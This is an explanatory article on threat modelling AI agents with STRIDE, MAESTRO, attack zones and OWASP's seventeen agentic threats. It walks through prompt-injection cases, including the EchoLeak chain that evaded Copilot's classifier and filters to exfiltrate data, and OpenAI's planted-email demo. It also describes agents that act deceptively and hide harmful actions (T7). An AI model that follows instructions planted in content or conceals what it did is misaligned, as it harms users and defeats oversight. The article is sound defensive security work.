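# Threat modelling AI agents with attack trees and OWASP guidance

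## AI agents, prompt injection and threat modelling

An AI agent is software in which a language model works towards a goal by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function that reads or changes something outside the model, such as a shell, a database or an email account. Agents read a lot of text written by strangers and act with permissions their owners gave them, so an attacker who gets the right text in front of an agent can sometimes steer it. Threat modelling means working out in advance how that could happen in a particular system and what to do about it. Security engineers did this for ordinary software long before language-model agents existed. Among those adapting the practice to agents is OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a nonprofit foundation that publishes ranked lists of software risks and began this work in late 2024.

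### The agent loop

When a user asks an assistant to summarise her unread email, the software around the model first assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before its next step. The context includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, descriptions of the available tools, and perhaps notes from earlier sessions. The model reads this and produces a step, in this case a call to the mail tool to fetch the unread messages. Ordinary code runs the tool and adds the result, say the text of six emails, to the context. The model then reads the whole context again and produces another step. It might open an attachment, look up a sender in the company directory, or write the summary and stop. The software may also save a note to memory, for instance that this user likes invoices listed first, and that note will appear in the context in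 a later session.

Most agents add to this loop. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), the foundation's reference document on threats to agents, lists planning, memory and tool use as the typical elements. Memory may last for one session or persist across many. Tools may be functions inside the program or run on separate servers that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tool servers and reading their tool descriptions. Agents also vary widely in how much freedom they have. In some products a programmer fixes the sequence of steps in advance, while in others the model's output determines nearly everything. Several agents can also divide a job, often with a coordinating agent that assigns subtasks, and one agent's output then becomes part of another's context.

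Many agents also use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the request and adds them to the context. The model can then answer from material that was not in its training data. A retrieved passage poses much the same security risk as an email, because an attacker may have written it and it enters the same context as the user's request.

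### Why text can take over an agent

The model receives the system prompt, the request and the six emails as one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Developers can put labels around the emails and train the model to give those labels weight, but the labels are part of the same sequence, and only the model's training enforces them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes that inside a language model there is neither data nor instruction, only the next token to predict.

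Prompt injection exploits this. An attacker writes text that the developer meant the model to treat as data, and the model follows it as an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the agent. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and hides the instructions in content it will read, such as an email or a web page. In David C's example, a recruiter's system uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides text in his CV telling the model to approve it for interview.

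The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. According to SC Media, OWASP described it narrowly in 2023 and tied it closely to jailbreaks, in which users persuade a chatbot to ignore its safety rules. By 2025, OWASP was distinguishing direct from indirect prompt injection and including examples that involve retrieval. This change matters for agents because a stranger hijacking someone's assistant is a different problem from a user jailbreaking their own chatbot.

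OpenAI describes such a hijacking in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), a post about the agent in its web browser. The company trained a language model to attack the agent, letting it test and revise each injection in a simulator before settling on a final version. In the demonstration, the attacker plants an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent finds the email, follows its instructions, and sends a letter of resignation to the user's chief executive instead of writing the reply. The user had not been careless, since her request was routine and the agent had to read her mail to carry it out. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but it provides little evidence of how often similar attacks would succeed in practice, because OpenAI's attacker could see the agent's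 private reasoning and outsiders can't. OpenAI used the finding to retrain the agent.

Ariel Fogel, a security researcher and OWASP contributor, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (2026) that an injection usually led to a bad answer before models had tools. Once a model can act, he says, the same injection can set off a chain of real actions.

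Engineers already know a similar attack, SQL injection, which is nearly thirty years old. The attacker types a database command into a web form field meant for a name or an address, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the user's value separately, so the database engine cannot interpret the value as a command, whatever it contains. David C complains that his colleagues expect a similar fix for prompt injection, even though current language models have no separate channel for data.

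Developers can reduce the risk of prompt injection by running a detector over incoming text, training the model to rank the developer's instructions above anything it finds in a document, or marking untrusted passages. Blocking known bad phrases helps much less, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. *MATRA*, a threat-modelling framework for agents (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026), concludes that existing defences can make a successful injection less likely or help to detect it but cannot eliminate it, and cites benchmarks in which the protection was limited and inconsistent. OpenAI also considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

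David C's argument is based on how current models work and isn't a proof. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries mitigate SQL injection. A design that actually kept instructions and data apart could change that. Anyone deploying an agent now should still assume that some injections will succeed, and plan on that basis.

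### Confused deputies and least privilege

A program in this position is a confused deputy, an older term in computer security for a program tricked into using its privileges on behalf of someone who has fewer. Guidance that the Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describes a procurement agent with broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. The actions look legitimate in the audit log because a trusted agent performed them. Engineers can usually fix a classical confused deputy, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and proposes treating the risk as permanent, which means asking what an attacker could do with direct control of the agent's tools.

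The standard response is least privilege, which means giving each component only the permissions its job requires. An assistant that summarises email has to read the mailbox but does not have to send anything. If it has no sending function, an injected instruction to forward the user's tax documents by email cannot be carried out, although other ways to leak them may remain. The Australian centre and its partners name two common breaches of the rule, a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. Least privilege also makes agents less useful, because an assistant that cannot send mail also cannot set an out-of-office reply.

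### Threat modelling and STRIDE

Deciding which permissions an agent can safely hold takes some knowledge of how an attack would run through it. Threat modelling is a general way to get that knowledge. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen practitioners and academics in 2020, defines it as analysing representations of a system to bring out concerns about security and privacy. Because a team works from a drawing or a description, it can begin before any code exists, when the design is still easy to change. At the highest level, the team answers four questions in order: what system it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about each problem, and whether it has done all this well enough.

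The questions are older than the Manifesto. Adam Shostack introduced them in his book on threat modelling, according to Tufts University's course pages. Answering the first question for the inbox assistant means making an inventory, which a University of Wisconsin–Madison course chapter says should cover users, active components, data and trust boundaries. A trust boundary is a line in a diagram where data or control passes between parts that deserve different degrees of trust. The assistant has an obvious one where outside mail enters the context. The planted email is an answer to the second question. Removing the sending function, or making the user confirm each message, would be an answer to the third, and answering the fourth requires somebody to try the attack.

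Shostack's *Threat Modeling*, an introduction on his website, says that starting from the architecture lets a team focus on the systems that matter most instead of reacting to whatever a penetration test happens to find. The Manifesto prescribes no particular method, but it warns against dwelling on the problem without getting to solutions and against searching for a single perfect diagram.

The second question is the hard one, since "what can go wrong?" gives a tired engineer nothing to hold on to. STRIDE, a checklist that came out of Microsoft in the late 1990s, breaks it into six kinds of threat, and the initials make up the name. Here each has an example from the inbox assistant:

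- **Spoofing**: pretending to be someone else, as when an email claims to come from the user's manager.
- **Tampering**: changing data without the right to, such as the assistant's saved notes.
- **Repudiation**: acting and then being able to deny it, because no reliable record ties the action to the actor. If the log shows only that the assistant sent a message, it may be impossible to say on whose instructions.
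- **Information disclosure**: exposing data to people with no right to it, such as the tax documents.
- **Denial of service**: making the system unusable, perhaps with a message that keeps the agent looping until the budget runs out.
- **Elevation of privilege**: gaining powers beyond one's authorisation, which is what the sender of a planted email does when the agent uses the owner's permissions for him.

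An analyst usually checks each element of the diagram against the six STRIDE threat categories. STRIDE predates language models, and OWASP cautions in *Agentic AI* that practitioners have to extend such methods or map them to AI vulnerabilities.

### OWASP and its Agentic Security Initiative

OWASP began in December 2001 and became a United States nonprofit in 2004. Volunteers write its guidance on language models, which anyone may reuse under open licences, but OWASP cannot require anyone to follow it. According to OWASP, a small group of security researchers started this work in May 2023 with a Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models. By early 2024 the project had over 600 contributing experts.

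One entry on that list was excessive agency, which covers applications with more functions, permissions or autonomy than they need. Agents greatly widened the problem this entry describes. OWASP (2024) launched the Agentic Security Initiative on 15 December 2024, arguing that planning, persistent memory and the ability to run code or call outside services all brought new risks, and that multi-agent systems raised doubts about how far human oversight could scale. The initiative promised to publish a threat model in early 2025. That document is *Agentic AI*, which had reached version 1.1 by December 2025. OWASP (2025) renamed the parent project the GenAI Security Project in March and gave it flagship status.

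OWASP (2026) put the project's membership above 30,000 in September, but that figure counts people on LinkedIn, whose connection to the project is much weaker than an author's. Companies that sell security products sponsor the project and praise its lists in its press releases. The guidance is best read as the considered opinion of practitioners, some of whom have products to sell.

It is not entirely clear how far the record of real attacks supports that opinion. OWASP's 2026 list for language-model applications ranks prompt injection first for the third time running, but Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that few recorded incidents lie behind the ranking. Two months earlier, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) described a separate OWASP report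 on agents alone and called injection the technique that connects most of the report's incidents. OWASP also maps prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its separate list of risks for agents. Both accounts may be right, since the first covers every kind of language-model application and the second covers only agents, with coding agents supplying most of the new attack data.

### The order of work

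Published methods for threat modelling agents use different terms, and some leave out a step, but they follow roughly the same order. The team first draws a diagram of the system, which for the inbox assistant shows the mailbox, the model, the tools, the memory store and the routes by which text moves between them. The team then lists threats, usually using a published catalogue, because few people would think of a poisoned memory unprompted.

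A list of threats doesn't show which ones can reach anything valuable, so the team traces attack paths, the ordered steps from an attacker's entry point to a harm. For example, a planted email enters the model's context, and the model then uses the mail tool to send out tax documents. Several paths often lead to the same harm. An attack tree combines them in one diagram, with the attacker's goal at the root and AND and OR nodes that break it down into steps the team can judge one by one. The team can then check whether a proposed control blocks every path or only the most obvious one.

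Van hamme and colleagues add a step after the data flow diagram, in which they ask the system's owners how much harm it would do to lose the confidentiality, integrity or availability of each asset. They build attack trees only for the harms that the owners care about, then score the trees and compare controls by how far each lowers the score. They rely on expert judgement for the scores and suggest that results from attack tests could improve them. Such tests also answer the Manifesto's fourth question, but only until the system changes. If someone connects the assistant to the company calendar, for example, the team has to return to the diagram.

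## Drawing the system: data flows, trust boundaries and zones

Teams usually draw the system as a data flow diagram. Microsoft's training page *Data-flow diagram elements* lists five elements. A process is a task that receives data and changes it or passes it on. A data store keeps data, briefly or permanently. An external entity is a person, program or store outside the team's direct control. Data flows are movements of data between these, which the team draws as arrows. Trust boundaries are lines across those arrows.

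For the inbox assistant, the external entities are the user and everyone who writes to her. The data stores are the mailbox, the company directory and the assistant's saved notes. The processes are the model, the program that runs the agent loop, the mail tool, and the easily forgotten browser or mail client that displays the answer. Course notes from Edinburgh Napier University give the rule that every flow must start or end at a process. An arrow directly from the mailbox to the saved notes breaks this rule, so the team has to find the program that does the copying, which is also where a check could go.

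### Boundaries around text

Trust boundaries in an ordinary diagram tend to follow accounts, machines and networks. The assistant logs in to the mailbox with the user's credentials over an encrypted connection, so a conventional diagram would put the mailbox on the trusted side of the boundary. This is correct about who can open the mailbox, but it doesn't account for who wrote the emails in it, and a stranger can send one without any credentials.

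The Napier notes place a trust boundary wherever data crosses an interface and its source is in any way uncertain. For an agent, that means asking who could have written each kind of text that reaches the model. Mail from colleagues and mail from outside come through the same tool but need separate arrows on the diagram. Calendar invitations also need a boundary because anyone can send them, as does the company directory if employees can edit their own job titles.

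Microsoft describes the same difficulty more generally in its guidance, noting that data and control paths blur in AI systems and that failures often occur where components join. Bishop Fox, a security-testing firm, points out that no single symbol fits an agent, because it is a process, a data store, a data flow and an actor at once. It may also be a trusted insider to one process and a potentially hostile outsider to another. Drawing the model, the loop program and the memory store as separate shapes avoids most of this problem.

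Shostack (2026) writes in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on language-model threats, that data flow diagrams can represent language models and MCP servers without any extension. He seems to be right about the symbols, but people put trust boundaries in the wrong place or forget them. He mentions a student on one of his courses who called a diagram made by a language model "pretty good" although it had no trust boundaries and the class had already discussed why they matter.

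### Five zones for following an attack

A correct diagram of a real agent can have dozens of arrows without showing which to follow first. Christian Schneider (2026) groups the parts of an agent system into five zones in *Threat modeling agentic AI*, an article published in February and since revised. Schneider is a security architect who sells assessments based on this method. He offers the zones as a way to trace where malicious text enters, what it triggers and how it spreads, rather than as another list of threats.

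| Zone | What enters | What leaves | Easily overlooked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Input surfaces | User requests, emails, retrieved documents, replies from outside services, MCP tool descriptions | Text for the context | Tool descriptions, metadata of attached files |
| 2. Planning and reasoning | The whole context | A goal, a choice of tools, the arguments for each call | Results of the agent's own earlier steps |
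| 3. Tool execution | Calls that the model has chosen | Changes in outside systems, results that return to the context | Strangers' text inside the result of a sound tool |
| 4. Memory and state | Conversation history, intermediate results, saved preferences | Notes that enter later contexts | Cached retrievals, summaries from another user's session |
| 5. Inter-agent communication | Messages from other agents | Requests and results for other agents | Instructions inside structured data |

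According to Schneider, most teams that lay the zones over their architecture discover entry points they had not considered, especially indirect ones in the first zone. This is a consultant's impression, and he gives no counts. Tool descriptions are one entry point that teams can miss, because they look like documentation. The model reads them when choosing a tool, and the MCP server's developer, who wrote them, may be able to change them after the team has approved the server. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, a playbook that builds on OWASP's work, lists such a change among twelve threats that it describes as inadequately covered elsewhere. Another of the twelve is a tool result whose wording gets the model to reveal its system prompt.

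Tool results are easy to miss for a different reason: the tool itself may be sound. The inbox assistant's mail tool can work exactly as its developer intended and still return six emails that anyone could have written. A diagram that shows only the call to the tool leaves out the flow back to the model, which is the flow that needs a trust boundary.

*Every Component Passed Review*, a 2026 conference talk by Schneider, assigns each zone a level of trust. Input surfaces get none, and neither do instructions found in the context during planning. Tool execution is trusted only for the current task. Trust in memory is uncertain, because a summary saved in one user's session can enter another user's context days later. A message from another agent deserves no more trust than the least trustworthy input that agent has read.

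Every hand-off between zones is a trust boundary, and Schneider gives questions to ask at each one. Between planning and tools, the team checks whether access covers only the current task and whether a person approves sensitive actions. Between tools and memory, it checks whether an unvalidated result can end up in a permanent note. When the agent retrieves a note from memory, the team checks whether the note still has a record of its source.

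The zones overlap more than the table suggests. In one of Schneider's examples, a retrieved document belongs to the input surfaces, while the retriever belongs to tool execution. Hidden instructions in a tool description come under planning in his article, but under the hand-off from input to planning in his slides. Two teams could therefore label the same diagram differently, so counts of findings per zone are not worth comparing across teams. This inconsistency does less harm here than it would in a classification, because the purpose of the zones is to get somebody to follow the arrows.

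### The seven layers of MAESTRO

A year before Schneider's article, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a different division of agent systems. Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, introduced it under the name MAESTRO, which stands for Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome. It has seven layers:

1. Foundation models, meaning the language model or other model at the core.
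2. Data operations, which include databases, document stores and retrieval.
3. Agent frameworks, the libraries from which developers build the agent.
4. Deployment and infrastructure, such as servers and containers.
5. Evaluation and observability, meaning tests, logs and monitoring.
6. Security and compliance, which cuts across all the others.
7. The agent ecosystem, where agents meet users, business applications and one another.

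Huang lists threats for each layer, and a team works through the layers in turn. This helps the team find parts missing from the diagram. For the inbox assistant, checking the fifth layer might reveal a log store holding copies of the user's mail. Anyone who can read the logs can read that mail, but a team that only traced attacks from the inbox could miss the log store, because a planted email can do harm without passing through it.

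The layers are less help in working out what happens next, which is the purpose of the zones. The MAESTRO playbook assigns a changed tool description to the agent frameworks and agent ecosystem layers. A team learns from this which parts of the technology to inspect, but not that the model may read the new description, call a second tool and send the result to a stranger.

Huang's third step, after decomposing the system and going through its layers, is to look for threats that cross between layers. In his example, an attacker breaks into a container and uses that access to corrupt the agent's data store, which poisons the model's next update. He names five kinds of cross-layer threat but says little about how to find a particular one. Schneider uses both methods, first tracing attacks through the zones and then going through MAESTRO's layers to look for gaps.

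Shostack rates the effort needed to learn MAESTRO as very high, because it does not follow the four questions that threat modellers commonly use. However, he was comparing it with his own tool and did not evaluate which threats MAESTRO finds. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Applying MAESTRO to Real-World Agentic AI Threat Models* describes an attempt to save labour by building the classification into an automated tool that examines an agent's code as part of the release process.

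### EchoLeak, zone by zone

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their organisation's mail, files and chats. Aim Labs, a security company's research department, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft had fixed it on its own servers by the time both disclosed it in June. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) identifies the defence that failed at each step of the attack, based on public material and without reproducing the attack.

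The attack began in the input surfaces with an email from outside the organisation. Microsoft's prompt-injection classifier let the email through because the message never mentioned an AI system and read like a request to its human recipient. Schneider's slides attribute the attack to invisible text, whereas Ravia's account attributes the evasion to the phrasing. The researchers also made the email cover many everyday office subjects so that Copilot would be more likely to retrieve it. The employee did not have to open it. When she later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, the retriever placed the email in the context beside internal documents.

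During planning and reasoning, the model treated the email's contents as instructions to select the most sensitive information in its context and write it into a web address in its answer. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" because text from an untrusted source made the model use trusted data without the user's consent.

The researchers needed several attempts to get the data out. Copilot could not send email by itself, so they tried to send the data out through its answer. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed links written in an alternative syntax, so the attack worked if the employee clicked one. Next they had the model produce an image instead of a link, because browsers fetch images automatically. The page's security policy blocked this by allowing images only from approved domains. One approved domain belonged to a SharePoint service that would fetch outside addresses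 on request, but the employee had to accept an invitation. A similar Microsoft Teams service did not require an invitation, so the attack worked without a click.

The attack made little use of memory and state. The attacker could also obtain earlier chat messages because they were in the context, but the attack did not depend on saving anything for later. It did not use inter-agent communication.

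The exfiltration (sending data to someone with no right to it) is the step that fits the zones worst. The browser, not a tool, sent the data out while displaying an answer. In a related attack tree, Schneider lists image rendering as one of the exfiltration routes and assigns exfiltration to tool execution, but a team that takes "tool" literally could easily end its analysis at the model's answer. The browser's role is harder to miss if the data flow diagram shows it as a process with its own arrow to the internet. Reddy and Gujral recommend that security reviews cover prompts, retrieval and the surfaces that display answers, as well as the usual interfaces.

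The outbound arrow sometimes belongs on the provider's side of the diagram. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a similar attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research feature when it was connected to a user's Gmail. The provider's servers sent the request to the attacker's site, so an organisation that monitored its employees' browsers and computers might not have seen it.

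Microsoft scored EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. According to the same analysis, Microsoft knew of no case where attackers had exploited it against customers. EchoLeak is therefore good evidence that this kind of attack could work against a widely used product, but it doesn't show how often such attacks succeed.

### Reviewing each component with STRIDE

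An older Microsoft post explains the appeal of applying STRIDE to a diagram element by element. Microsoft's trainers used to ask engineers to brainstorm about a diagram, but found that a chart of threats worked much better.

Schneider imagines four components of an enterprise assistant like Copilot passing such a review. The table lists his findings with the relevant STRIDE categories and the events in EchoLeak.

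| Component | STRIDE categories | Why it passes | What happened in EchoLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email ingestion | Spoofing, information disclosure | Access to the mailbox needs authentication and has limits; standard checks partly validate senders | An ordinary email arrived from outside |
| Retrieval | Tampering | Software parses and filters the text, and the system places no direct trust in it | The retriever put the email beside internal documents |
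| Model | Tampering, elevation of privilege | Access controls protect the model and the system prompt; the model receives no user privileges directly | The model followed the email |
| Tool connectors | Elevation of privilege | An allow-list and permission checks limit what each connector can do | Copilot read only material that the employee could read |

Schneider concludes that a system can move through legitimate states and end up acting against its owner's interests. He says STRIDE does not naturally model hostile text that influences later reasoning, cause and effect between parts of the system, or harmful combinations of individually permitted steps.

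The argument is persuasive, but the example simplifies the real case. The second row should not have passed. A reviewer who wrote that the system placed no direct trust in retrieved text would have been wrong, because the model acted on that text, and a careful review of that component alone could have found this. The table also omits the link filter and the image policy, both of which failed. Finally, the example doesn't show how Microsoft actually reviewed Copilot.

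Microsoft classified EchoLeak as an injection vulnerability, although according to Schneider's slides it involved none. GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711*, a copy of the vulnerability record, contains Microsoft's label, CWE-74, a standard category for software that fails to neutralise special elements in its output before another component uses them. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records command injection. Ravia, who had good reason to stress the novelty of his team's find, describes a mixture of AI vulnerabilities and traditional ones such as the bypass of the image policy. Some components were broken in ways that reviewers knew how to look for well before Copilot.

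EchoLeak followed a known pattern. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that a researcher found a similar chain in the same product in February 2024, in which a phishing email made Copilot retrieve sensitive mail and hide it in a link for the user to click. Microsoft fixed it that July. On the day Aim Labs published, the developer and blogger Simon Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. A reviewer in early 2025 could have started from a known attack path and looked for other ways for data to leave the system.

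Still, a better link filter and a stricter image policy would have blocked only this route for leaking data, and the model would have kept following instructions in strangers' emails. In June 2026 Microsoft published a record of another Copilot flaw, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), which also let an outsider obtain information by command injection. The record does not describe the attack chain, so it shows only that the same class of flaw recurred. Schneider is right on the larger point that sound components do not by themselves make a system safe.

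### Does STRIDE fail for agents?

Schneider's argument is narrower than its headline suggests. He writes that an attack like EchoLeak looks compliant when a team applies STRIDE to each component, but not when the team applies it to the attack path. In his slides, he adds that STRIDE still works for the component-oriented parts of an architecture.

Five of the six STRIDE categories apply to this path, all except denial of service. A stranger's email passes for a request that the employee would want carried out, which is spoofing, and it changes what Copilot does, which is tampering. Following an instruction in the email, Copilot leaves the email out of its sources, so the employee cannot trace the answer to its cause, which is repudiation. Internal data reaches an outsider, which is information disclosure. The outsider has also used the employee's access through a confused deputy, which is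 elevation of privilege.

Other critics go further. Huang accepts STRIDE as a starting point but says that its scope is too narrow to cover data poisoning and inputs crafted to fool a model, and that it handles autonomous behaviour and interactions between agents poorly. *Securing Agentic AI* (2025) similarly finds that STRIDE is poor at modelling emergent behaviour and agents' reasoning. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* attributes the difficulty to threat modelling having developed around deterministic software with known code paths.

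STRIDE's categories are wide enough for most of Huang's examples, which answers part of this criticism. Sophos' *Unravelling the attack surface of AI systems* applies STRIDE to AI and puts poisoned datasets and crafted inputs under tampering, and prompt injection under both spoofing and tampering. Autonomy is harder to model because an agent can create flows at run time that no diagram shows, but that difficulty affects the zones and the layers as well.

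Fitting a known attack into a category, however, is much easier than thinking of the attack. An engineer who sees the word "tampering" beside an arrow labelled "email" may think of someone altering a message in transit and move on. Shostack maintains that STRIDE applies to the whole system, including the parts with a language model, but concedes that it may not always cover threats specific to such models. His supplement, PHANTOM-B, is a list of eight prompts to use on each language-model component, including prompt injection, over-reliance on the model and missing security engineering. It will remind a team that the model may follow instructions in an email, but it won't trace the data onward to the browser, and Shostack says it has a narrower focus than STRIDE or attack trees.

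Others adapt STRIDE itself. *STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong, 2026) builds a six-phase assessment around a version for AI systems and reports that attacks on a chatbot succeeded 80% of the time before the repairs and 15% afterwards. This was a single case study in a sandbox. The drop measures how well the repairs worked, not whether ordinary STRIDE, applied with the same care, would have led to the same ones.

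Neither Schneider nor Shostack offers evidence that would settle the matter, such as a trial in which teams used different methods on the same agent. Each also sells services connected with his own approach. Their disagreement is fairly small, since both would keep STRIDE and add something for language models. Schneider's addition seems to matter more for a case like EchoLeak, because the path has to be drawn before anyone can apply STRIDE's six categories to it.

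Tracing attack paths takes considerably more work than reviewing components, because the number of paths grows faster than the number of components. If the inbox assistant takes in text from six untrusted sources and has four ways to send data out, there are twenty-four combinations to consider, even before counting the different routes between each source and exit. Few teams will trace them all, so they need a way to decide which threats apply to their system and which paths are worth tracing.

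## OWASP's list of agentic threats and its decision path

OWASP's *Agentic AI* lists seventeen numbered threats to agents and includes six yes-or-no questions, called the decision path, for working out which of them apply to a given system. OWASP released the first version, which covered T1 to T15, on 17 February 2025. Version 1.1, which appears to be the latest, followed in December 2025 and added T16, the abuse of protocols such as MCP, and T17, the compromise of components from outside suppliers.

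Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, call version 1.1 a minor update to align the document with another OWASP list. The updated document includes a supply-chain threat, T17, but a few pages earlier OWASP still writes that it has introduced no new threat for supply chains, because its list for language-model applications already covers them. Someone who reads only the earlier passage will wrongly conclude that the list has no such threat.

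OWASP includes only threats that agents create or change. It refers readers to other guides for flaws in ordinary web applications and APIs, and for general attacks on machine learning. It also treats weaknesses in retrieval as a general language-model problem and leaves the details to its other list. A team that has checked T1 to T17 may therefore have examined the agent's memory closely but barely examined the document store beside it. OWASP tells teams to include the general threats in their own threat models.

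### Six questions and seventeen threats

The table lists OWASP's questions in order, with the threats to consider if the answer is yes. The threat numbers are not a ranking. RCE (remote code execution) means that an attacker gets a machine to run code of their choosing.

| Question | Threat | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does the agent plan its own steps? | T6 Intent Breaking & Goal Manipulation | An attacker changes what the agent is trying to do |
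| | T7 Misaligned & Deceptive Behaviors | The agent does something harmful or forbidden in pursuit of a goal, and may conceal it |
| | T8 Repudiation & Untraceability | Nobody can establish afterwards what the agent did or why |
| 2. Does it use stored memory? | T1 Memory Poisoning | An attacker plants false or malicious content in short-term or long-term memory |
| | T5 Cascading Hallucination Attacks | A model's false statement spreads through memory, tools or other agents |
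| 3. Does it act through tools? | T2 Tool Misuse | An attacker gets the agent to use its tools harmfully while staying within its permissions |
| | T3 Privilege Compromise | An attacker exploits badly managed permissions to do things nobody authorised |
| | T4 Resource Overload | An attacker exhausts computing power, memory or service quotas |
| | T11 Unexpected RCE and Code Attacks | An attacker gets the agent to write or run harmful code |
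| | T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | An attacker exploits flaws in the protocols that connect agents and tools |
| | T17 Supply Chain Compromise | A harmful model, library, tool or other component becomes part of the agent |
| 4. Does it rely on authentication? | T9 Identity Spoofing & Impersonation | An attacker acts as a user or an agent, perhaps with stolen credentials |
| 5. Does it need people? | T10 Overwhelming Human in the Loop | An attacker overloads human reviewers, who then approve too much |
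| | T15 Human Manipulation | An attacker exploits people's trust in the agent to mislead them |
| 6. Does it work with other agents? | T12 Agent Communication Poisoning | An attacker puts false information into messages between agents |
| | T13 Rogue Agents in Multi-Agent Systems | A malicious or compromised agent operates inside the system |
| | T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | A person exploits the way agents delegate to and trust one another |

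Some of these threats, such as T2 and T3, are easy to confuse. In one of OWASP's examples of T2, an attacker tampers with the function call of a booking agent that has permission to reserve seats, and it reserves 500 instead of one. In an example of T3, an attacker persuades an agent to switch on temporary administrator rights for troubleshooting, and a misconfiguration lets the attacker keep them. Tighter permissions would deal with the second attack but might not prevent the first, where a limit on the number of seats would help more.

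T12, T13 and T16 can all produce a bad message between agents. T12 applies when the fault is in the content, as when an attacker forges messages to make several agents appear to agree. T13 applies when the sender is hostile. If an attacker has taken over the agent that approves payments, for example, its messages are genuine but the threat is still T13. T16 applies when the protocol lets an attacker skip a check, for example when a missing validation step allows one agent to approve a deletion without the user's consent.

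T7 is harder to define because OWASP describes it in two ways. In the summary of threats, it arises from the agent's own strategy for reaching a goal, without direct malicious input. The longer description begins with attackers who exploit prompt injection. The two cases need different responses, since a filter for hostile text won't stop an agent that breaks a rule after reading only trustworthy text. Anyone who labels a finding T7 should specify which case it is.

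The questions also separate the threats less cleanly than the table suggests. OWASP includes short-term memory in T1, and every agent has some of that, but developers whose agent saves nothing between sessions might answer no to the second question and skip T1. The same answer would remove T5, even though OWASP explains that a false statement can also be reinforced when an agent reviews its own output or when agents pass it among themselves. T8 comes under planning, but missing logs are just as much of a problem in a workflow whose steps a programmer fixed in advance. It is safer to read each group of threats even after answering no, and to write down why they don't apply.

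### The enterprise copilot

OWASP lists the threats for three example systems, although it promises four in its introduction. The first is an enterprise copilot, an assistant that can access an employee's email, files and calendar, as well as company systems such as customer records. It is similar to the inbox assistant but has more tools.

OWASP doesn't give its answers to the six questions for this system, but they are easy to infer. The copilot plans its own steps, keeps memories, uses tools, acts under the employee's authenticated identity and works with a person who relies on its answers, so the first five answers are yes. The description doesn't mention other agents, so the sixth is no. These answers lead to fourteen threats, but OWASP lists only eleven. Its examples are below, in numerical order.

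| Threat | OWASP's example for the copilot | Does OWASP start it with injected text? |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | The attacker poisons the copilot's memory, and data leaks whenever the user engages with it | Yes |
| T2 | The copilot searches the user's data and sends what it finds to the attacker in a calendar invitation | Yes |
| T3 | A misconfiguration lets an attacker query the document database for files he should not see | No |
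| T6 | The user asks for an email summary, but instructions in the mail make the copilot chain its tools to send data out | Yes |
| T7 | The copilot emails data to an outsider and still gives the user a proper summary | Yes |
| T8 | The copilot takes unintended actions, and without logs nobody can detect or investigate them | Yes |
| T9 | The copilot corrupts customer records under the user's identity | Yes |
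| T11 | The copilot runs malicious code on the machine where it operates | Yes |
| T15 | The copilot replaces a supplier's bank details with the attacker's, and the user sends the money | Yes |
| T16 | Malformed coordination messages skip a consent check | No |
| T17 | A poisoned prompt template from a remote source makes the copilot suggest steps that leak customer data | No |

OWASP leaves out three threats that the questions select, T4, T5 and T10, and gives no reason. T10 may be missing because a single employee confirming her own assistant's actions is not in the same position as a department with a queue of approvals, although she too can get tired of clicking "yes". The absence of T5 is harder to explain, because a copilot with a memory can save a false statement and repeat it for weeks. T16 raises a different problem, because the example involves the kind of coordination messages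 that agents exchange. If the copilot works with other agents, the sixth answer becomes yes and all seventeen threats are candidates.

The other two examples are an agent that monitors home security cameras, with ten threats, and one that processes employees' expense claims, with nine. T1, T2, T3, T6, T7 and T8 appear in all three lists. T17 appears only for the copilot, although the camera and expense systems presumably contain third-party software too. Perhaps whoever added T17 updated only the first example. A threat missing from one of these lists may still apply to a similar product.

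### What a checklist leaves out

This gives the team a useful checklist with an example for each entry. Engineers who had worried only about the inbox assistant sending mail would learn from T2 that a calendar invitation can carry data out just as well. In the bank-details example under T15, the copilot gives a wrong answer and the employee acts on it herself at her bank. A review limited to the agent's tool calls could easily miss this, because it involves no forbidden tool call and no leak.

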